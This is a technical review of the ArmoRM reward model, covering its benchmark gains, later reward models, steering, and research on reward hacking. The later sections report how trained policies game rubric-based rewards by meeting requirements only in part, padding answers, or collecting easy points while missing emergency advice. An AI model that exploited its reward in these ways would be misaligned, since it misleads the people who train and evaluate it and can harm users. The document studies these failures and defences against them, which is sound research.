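| | Backbone with its original single score | ArmoRM with fixed weights | ArmoRM with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 83.6 | 84.9 | 89.0 |
| Chat | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.9 |
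| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 62.3 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 92.5 | 97.3 |
| Older test sets | 74.9 | 75.3 | 74.3 |

All three columns use the same backbone, so its features evidently contained information that its original score did not capture well. This supports Wang and colleagues' design. But named ratings with fixed weights raised the overall score by only 1.3 points, and the gate added 4.1. About three quarters of the improvement came with the gate, which is the hardest part of ArmoRM to interpret.

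Fixed weights would be much easier to examine, because there are only 19 of them and people could argue about each one. But they score 4.1 points lower than the gate on RewardBench. The gate's higher accuracy shows that weights which depend on the prompt predict preferences better, but not that a person can understand those weights or that the ratings they multiply measure what their names describe.

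Some of the improvement may also come from training on data similar to the test material. Half of the Reasoning score comes from 447 mathematics pairs from PRM800K, Hunter Lightman and colleagues' dataset of step-by-step solutions. The gate's training data includes 80,000 pairs from the same source, and neither paper states whether any pairs appear in both sets. On the mathematics pairs, accuracy rose from 77.9% for the backbone to 98.7% for ArmoRM, while the average over six programming languages rose only from about 95% to 96%. The mathematics pairs account for about 2.3 points of ArmoRM's 5.4-point overall lead over its backbone.

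These pairs may not measure mathematical judgement very well either. In each pair, the better answer is a reference solution and the worse one comes from a language model, so a model could score highly just by favouring the style of the reference solutions. In Lambert and colleagues' results, Qwen1.5-7B, a small chat model, got 93.7% of the pairs right, while the much stronger GPT-4o got only 72.5%.

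The shared source explains less of the gap between the gate and fixed weights. About 3.2 of those 4.1 points come from Chat Hard, where the gate ranked about 66 more of the 456 pairs correctly. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that adapting the weights to the prompt helps most in difficult cases. That is plausible, but they did not publish the weights for those prompts, which would show whether the gate gave more weight to objectives such as instruction following.

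### ArmoRM against later reward models

ArmoRM was the top open model on RewardBench in 2024, but *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that it had fallen to 24th by September 2025. RewardBench has also become less informative. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench did not reliably bring better results on seven newer tests. ArmoRM's gain over its backbone, from 83.6 to 89.0, falls in that range.

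*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), an early comparison on other tasks, reported similar scores for ArmoRM and the first Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a single-score model of the same size. ArmoRM averaged 0.599 on one measure of correctness and 0.567 on another, while the Skywork model averaged 0.602 and 0.566.

RewardBench 2 is harder than RewardBench. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about 70% of its prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. In most categories, a model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. ArmoRM scores 66.5 on RewardBench 2, far below the 84.1 of the newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and colleagues report averages of 67.4 for ArmoRM and 85.8 for the Skywork model across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and five other tests.

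Skywork-Reward-V2 uses ordinary Bradley-Terry training and gives a single score. Its developers focused on the data, using people and language models together to select 26 million preference pairs. Accuracy is therefore no longer a reason to choose ArmoRM, and a developer would have to want the breakdown into named objectives for its own sake. The comparison doesn't show that named objectives reduce accuracy, because the two models differ in their data as well as their design.

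### Fewer objectives, or simpler weights

The Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM), published under the account name LxzGordon, allows a fairer comparison because it adds ratings and a gate to an existing single-score model. It starts from the first version of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and predicts only the five HelpSteer qualities, giving a range of likely ratings for each instead of a single number. Its developers then froze everything else and trained a gate on 80,000 preference pairs, following ArmoRM's example.

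URM scores 73.9 on RewardBench 2, and the single-score model it started from scores 73.1. URM is slightly better at following precise instructions and slightly worse on factuality and safety. Splitting the score into five ratings therefore did not reduce overall accuracy, but it improved it very little. Results on the original RewardBench would be harder to trust because URM's gate was trained on an earlier version of the Skywork preference data. Ghazaryan and Dönmez note that the next version left out 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

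URM's five coefficients are easier to take in than 19, and none of its objectives is an overall grade or a rating for code. But having few objectives does not explain why the gate weights them as it does.

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to using a gate at all, arguing that its nonlinear layers make it hard to see how important each objective is and that it needs additional training data. They instead set the weights with a formula that requires no training. They had a language model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, rate answers on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and then measured the entropy of each rule's ratings. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all possible ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy agreed less often with human choices, with a correlation of −0.96 on one safety dataset.

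ENCORE gives each rule a weight proportional to e^(−H/τ), where H is the rule's entropy and τ, normally 2, controls how much the weights differ. If two rules have entropies of 0.5 and 1.5, their weights are about 0.62 and 0.38, so the rule with lower entropy counts for more. The weights stay the same for every prompt.

The formula is transparent, but low entropy is a doubtful measure of reliability. A perfect judge that labels answers only as safe or unsafe would use each label half the time on pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, which is the highest entropy that two labels allow. ENCORE would therefore give its ratings less weight, even though they are all correct. Li and colleagues offer a proof that rules with the highest entropy end up with almost no weight in Bradley-Terry training, but it assumes that such rules do not rate better answers higher. The strong correlation they measured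 may hold only for their ten rules and the model that did the rating.

On RewardBench's safety tasks, ENCORE scored 88.5%, compared with 86.0% for a gate like ArmoRM's on the same ratings and 85.5% for equal weights. Nearly all of ENCORE's advantage over the gate came from one group of 136 questions that a model should refuse to answer. A gate can also help least on safety tasks, because most of the prompts call for similar qualities. Li and colleagues did not test ENCORE on Chat Hard, where ArmoRM's gate had its largest advantage over fixed weights.

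## Steering and reward hacking when a model is trained on the scores

RewardBench tests a reward model on existing answers, but during training the policy writes new ones and learns from those that score well. Benchmark accuracy therefore can't show that named objectives make a policy easier to steer or less likely to game its reward. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on ArmoRM's scores, change weights by hand to see whether its preferences moved as intended, or study whether the named ratings help people catch biases. A small study could test the last of these by planting a known bias in a reward model, showing half the reviewers the named ratings and the other half only the final score, and counting how many in each group find the bias.

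The published version of the paper adds a limitations section. It lists the model's 8-billion-parameter size, the single benchmark and the restriction to English, but not the lack of policy training. Wang and colleagues warn that malicious actors could exploit ArmoRM's legibility, and that a badly designed or poorly validated reward model could introduce biases into the policy. They recommend rigorous testing and monitoring before anyone uses the resulting policies in sensitive applications.

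The warning about malicious actors applies to people more than to policies. A policy in training receives only the final score, not the breakdown, and learns by trial what raises that score, so it can exploit an opaque reward model just as well as one with named objectives. A person could also probe ArmoRM by trial, since its parameters are public, but the named ratings would save some work.

### Letting the user choose the trade-off

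The best evidence for steering comes from Directional Preference Alignment, Wang's project before ArmoRM. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, trained one policy to serve users who want different balances of helpfulness and verbosity. The user's preference is a pair of numbers whose squares add up to 1, and the reward is

reward = v₁ × helpfulness + v₂ × verbosity

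Suppose one answer has ratings of 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and another has 78 and 90. A user who cares only about helpfulness weights the two ratings (1, 0), and the second answer scores higher, 78 to 70. A user who also wants brevity might choose weights of (0.8, −0.6). The first answer then scores 0.8 × 70 − 0.6 × 60 = 20, and the second scores 0.8 × 78 − 0.6 × 90 = 8.4.

An earlier method, SteerLM, let users request specific ratings, such as 10 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity. There may be no answer that fits the request, in which case the policy behaves unpredictably. Specifying a direction instead avoids this problem, because some achievable answer always scores highest along it.

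To get the ratings, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with ten outputs on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. They put the two preference numbers into the policy's system prompt and trained the policy by rejection sampling. For each training prompt, they drew five directions, generated 16 answers per direction, and kept the answer with the highest reward for that direction. They ran four rounds of this. The directions ranged from pure helpfulness to helpfulness with an equally weighted penalty on verbosity. They saw no need to reward verbosity, since it tends to rise with helpfulness.

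They compared the steerable policy with Zephyr-β, which started from the same checkpoint and learned from UltraFeedback through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs without a separate reward model. On 2,000 validation prompts, the steerable policy could match the DPO policy on one rating while beating it on the other, but the ratings came from the same reward model that had selected the training answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to 805 prompts with its own, the steerable policy beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo has different preferences from their reward model, and they acknowledge that fitting one set of preferences doesn't guarantee doing well on the other.

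This is evidence that a policy can learn to follow numerical trade-offs, but it covers only two objectives. One of them, verbosity, is unusually easy to steer because anyone can see whether an answer got shorter. A trade-off between honesty and helpfulness would be much harder to check. ArmoRM dropped this kind of control. Its gate sees only the prompt, so two users who ask the same question get the same weights, even if their preferences differ.

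### Training on hand-set mixtures of ArmoRM's ratings

A developer can still bypass the gate and mix the ratings by hand. Sharan Sahu and Martin Wells did this in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*. Their policy, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each training prompt, and they mixed two ArmoRM ratings, in proportions of 0.1 to 0.9, to determine which answer it should prefer. They evaluated the policy on five ratings, including three they hadn't used in training, which were honesty, coherence and one labelled "ArmoRM".

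With ordinary training methods, the policies did noticeably worse on the ratings left out of the mixture. Methods designed to handle shifts in preferences did better. Steering a policy towards some objectives can therefore make it worse on others, and a developer who checks only the chosen ratings would miss the decline.

ArmoRM supplied both the training signal and the final ratings, so the experiment cannot show that people would notice the improvements. Sahu and Wells also kept the proportions fixed during training, so they did not test whether a larger weight on an objective produces a larger change.

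In another experiment with human judgements, they used ArmoRM's ordinary final score to pick the best and worst of ten answers per prompt, and trained policies to prefer the best. They then took pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices, and checked whether training had shifted the policy's probabilities towards the answer people chose. The probabilities had shifted that way in 72% to 77% of pairs for the 1B policy, depending on the training method, and in 73% to 78% for an 8B policy.

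Sahu and Wells did not train the policies on HH-RLHF, and they describe it as a held-out test free of leakage. But the policies may have learned that dataset's preferences indirectly, because Wang and colleagues had trained ArmoRM's gate on 157,000 pairs from it. The test also measures the probabilities the policies assign to existing answers, not the quality of what they write.

### Ratings as a defence against reward hacking

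Zhang and colleagues, who combined Bradley-Terry training with named ratings, ran the most direct test of Wang's claim about reward hacking. They note that earlier work on multi-objective reward models focused on interpretability and steerability and left robustness in policy training largely unexamined. They argue that multiple objectives improve robustness because a policy has to do well on several qualities at once, which makes it harder to find a poor answer that scores highly.

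They built their reward models on gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, using about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection and human ratings from HelpSteer2. They kept only rated answers that also appeared in the pairs, so the ratings added labels but no new text. The policy, also gemma-2B-it, answered prompts from a different source, Unified-Feedback. The "gold" judge was a 7B reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. If the gold score fell while the training score rose, that would point to reward hacking.

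Zhang and colleagues applied this test in two ways. In reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that repeatedly nudges the policy towards higher-scoring answers. They set the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero, which makes hacking easier. In best-of-n sampling, they left the policy unchanged and used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of n answers, raising n from 1 to 405. A larger n raises the chance of finding an answer that the reward model overrates.

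| Reward used | Gold score in PPO | Gold score in best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for quality and length (ODIN) | fell | rose modestly |
| Single score with added text-generation training (GRM) | rose | fell under stronger selection |
| Single score plus separately trained ratings | rose steadily, ahead of ODIN and GRM | rose, but stayed below the plain single score |
| Single score and ratings trained on shared features | highest | highest |

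Adding separately trained ratings helped in PPO but hurt in best-of-n, because the ratings were less accurate than the single score they were averaged with. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of good rating data. Their solution, SMORM, trains the single score and the ratings together, so both kinds of data shape the backbone's features.

They also used SMORM's ratings to find out what had gone wrong with the plain single score. During PPO on that score, complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With SMORM's single score as the reward, all five rose. This is close to the use Wang and colleagues had in mind, since the named ratings showed which qualities the policy was gaining and losing. However, the ratings came from SMORM itself, and verbosity increased under both rewards.

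In GPT-4o's comparisons, the SMORM-trained policy beat the one trained on a plain single score 71% to 76% of the time, and the GRM-trained one 66% to 70% of the time. GPT-4o had instructions to consider the "level of detail", which may have favoured longer answers. The gold judge is also imperfect because it is another reward model, not a person. With the larger Mistral-7B backbone, neither the plain single score nor GRM showed clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts, but SMORM still did better.

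These results support Wang's view that ratings contain useful information that pairs leave out. But the single score gains as much from the ratings as the multi-objective approach does. SMORM can use the single score alone or average it with the ratings, and policies trained on the two versions did about equally well. A developer could therefore train the reward model with ratings, then discard them and keep most of the protection. The pairs also improved the ratings. With Mistral-7B and 40,000 pairs, joint training raised the RewardBench accuracy of the averaged ratings from 66.0% to 79.9%, and that of the single score from 68.5% to 77.8%.

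The results also don't carry over directly to ArmoRM. SMORM's advantage came from letting the ratings change the backbone, which stayed frozen in ArmoRM.

### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why SMORM's single score works so well by itself. Let s be the single score of an answer and m the average of its predicted ratings. Under certain conditions, every answer satisfies

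m ≥ c × s − ε

where c and ε are constants for a given reward model. The main condition is that the ratings, taken together, tend to rise with the single score. The features must also be bounded and varied enough for the regression to have a unique solution.

The proof splits the average rating into c × s, which changes with the single score, and a remainder that depends on features that don't affect the single score. The remainder can be positive or negative, but its size never exceeds ε. A high single score therefore guarantees a minimum average rating.

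A higher minimum average rating doesn't guarantee a higher actual average. Suppose c is 0.5 and ε is 1. An answer with a single score of 3 must have an average rating of at least 0.5, and an answer with a score of 2 must have at least 0. The actual averages could be 0.6 for the first and 1.8 for the second, so training would favor the answer with the worse ratings. To rule this out, the single scores would have to differ by more than 2ε/c, which is 4 in this example. The theorem doesn't require ε to be small, and a large ε makes the guarantee very weak.

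The theorem also concerns predicted ratings rather than actual quality. If a policy finds answers that get higher correctness ratings than they deserve, the inequality still holds while the answers get worse. m is a plain average of the HelpSteer2 ratings, so a higher verbosity rating raises it, just as a higher correctness rating does.

The theorem also doesn't explain why joint training helps. Its proof treats the features as fixed, so it would apply equally to ratings fitted afterwards to a frozen backbone like ArmoRM's. Zhang and colleagues argue separately that joint training reduces the model's prediction error because ratings that correlate with overall quality give it more information about the features it shares between tasks. That is plausible for answers like those in the training data, but reward hacking happens when the policy produces answers unlike them.

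### Policies that game readable criteria

Researchers have since trained policies on rubric rewards, which are much easier to read than ArmoRM's. A rubric lists requirements for one particular prompt, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance", and states a weight for each. A language model, called the verifier, checks which requirements an answer meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share. A reader can see what is being scored and how much it counts, without having to guess what a rating called "helpfulness" measures or why a gate produced certain weights.

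Policies game these rewards too. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a policy can discover poor answers that satisfy a rubric and then produce them repeatedly. The finding comes from experiments at Scale AI by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), reported in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and used three frontier models as a reference panel.

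At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often all three panel members rejected credit that the policy had newly gained for meeting a requirement. With the weak verifier, this rejection rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Some answers met only half of a two-part requirement, some left a required claim unstated, and some were only on the right topic.

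Even when the policy was trained with the strong verifier, only judges who used the rubric preferred it; judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less factually correct, less concise, less relevant and worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content and did not mention important faults.

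This is evidence that readable criteria alone do not prevent reward hacking. It applies to ArmoRM only by analogy, because ArmoRM has general ratings for correctness and verbosity that many rubrics lack. But any list of criteria can omit something, such as the confident tone that ArmoRM seemed to favour in Nadaf's small probes. Readable criteria did help with diagnosis, because they let Mahmoud and colleagues sort 53,447 wrongly credited requirements by type of failure, which a single score would not have allowed.

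### Changing how the criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum. If reminding a user to drink water adds as many points as recognising an emergency, a policy that misses the emergency can recover the points with easy advice. In the experiments, Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, and a language model graded its answers on two sets of criteria. Coverage measures how well the answers satisfy detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness measures how well they meet physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

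| Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When told "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the weighted sum wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Cutting answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged, so length was not the main cause, and a length correction like ArmoRM's would probably not have fixed the problem. In a separate test on 300 cases, naming an additional medical item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

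ProRubric, the proposed repair, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A group earns credit only if the answer meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. If recognising an emergency and advising hydration are in the same group, an answer that misses the emergency earns nothing for advising hydration. Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so how their scores are combined matters. But the stated failures are new content, which fits Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics had left things out. Even with both changes, appropriateness remained far below its level before training.

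Another result favours the single score. When the verifier read the same list of criteria but gave one overall verdict, the policy recovered nearly 40% of the loss, more than it did with the unaltered criteria in groups. The criteria were equally readable, but under the overall verdict, points for one criterion did not automatically make up for points missed on another.

ArmoRM's score is also a weighted sum. If correctness and style have equal coefficients, a gain of 0.3 in style cancels a loss of 0.3 in correctness. The gate can change the coefficients from prompt to prompt, but it can't make correctness a requirement. How much this matters probably depends on the task. On creative writing, two judges who saw no rubric almost always preferred the policy trained on a weighted sum to the original model. On science, one judge nearly always preferred the trained policy and the other usually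 preferred the original.

### Repairing the criteria

Yang and colleagues use a method called RubricArmor to try to find the gaps in a rubric before training starts. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault, and another confirms the fault. For a question about the capital of France, the first model might correctly name Paris but place it in Asia. A third model revises the rubric to catch the error, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. Wang and colleagues warn that readable criteria are easy to attack, but this also makes it easier for developers to find the weaknesses first.

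The revised rubrics chose the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a language model wrote in one attempt. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training on the one-attempt rubrics and 24.3% after training with RubricArmor. The stronger Qwen3-4B gained less, with win rates of 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%. Yang and colleagues regard the length-adjusted gains as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They also acknowledge that the method depends on language models to confirm the faults, so a mistaken judge can make a rubric worse.

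*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead intervenes during training, leaving out a random selection of the criteria at each step so that the policy cannot rely on any one of them being counted. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to unfamiliar prompts. A growing gap between their scores, or a growing share of criteria that only the training judge considers met, is a sign of reward hacking. Developers could monitor a policy trained on ArmoRM's scores similarly, by having independent judges rate the same 19 objectives throughout training.
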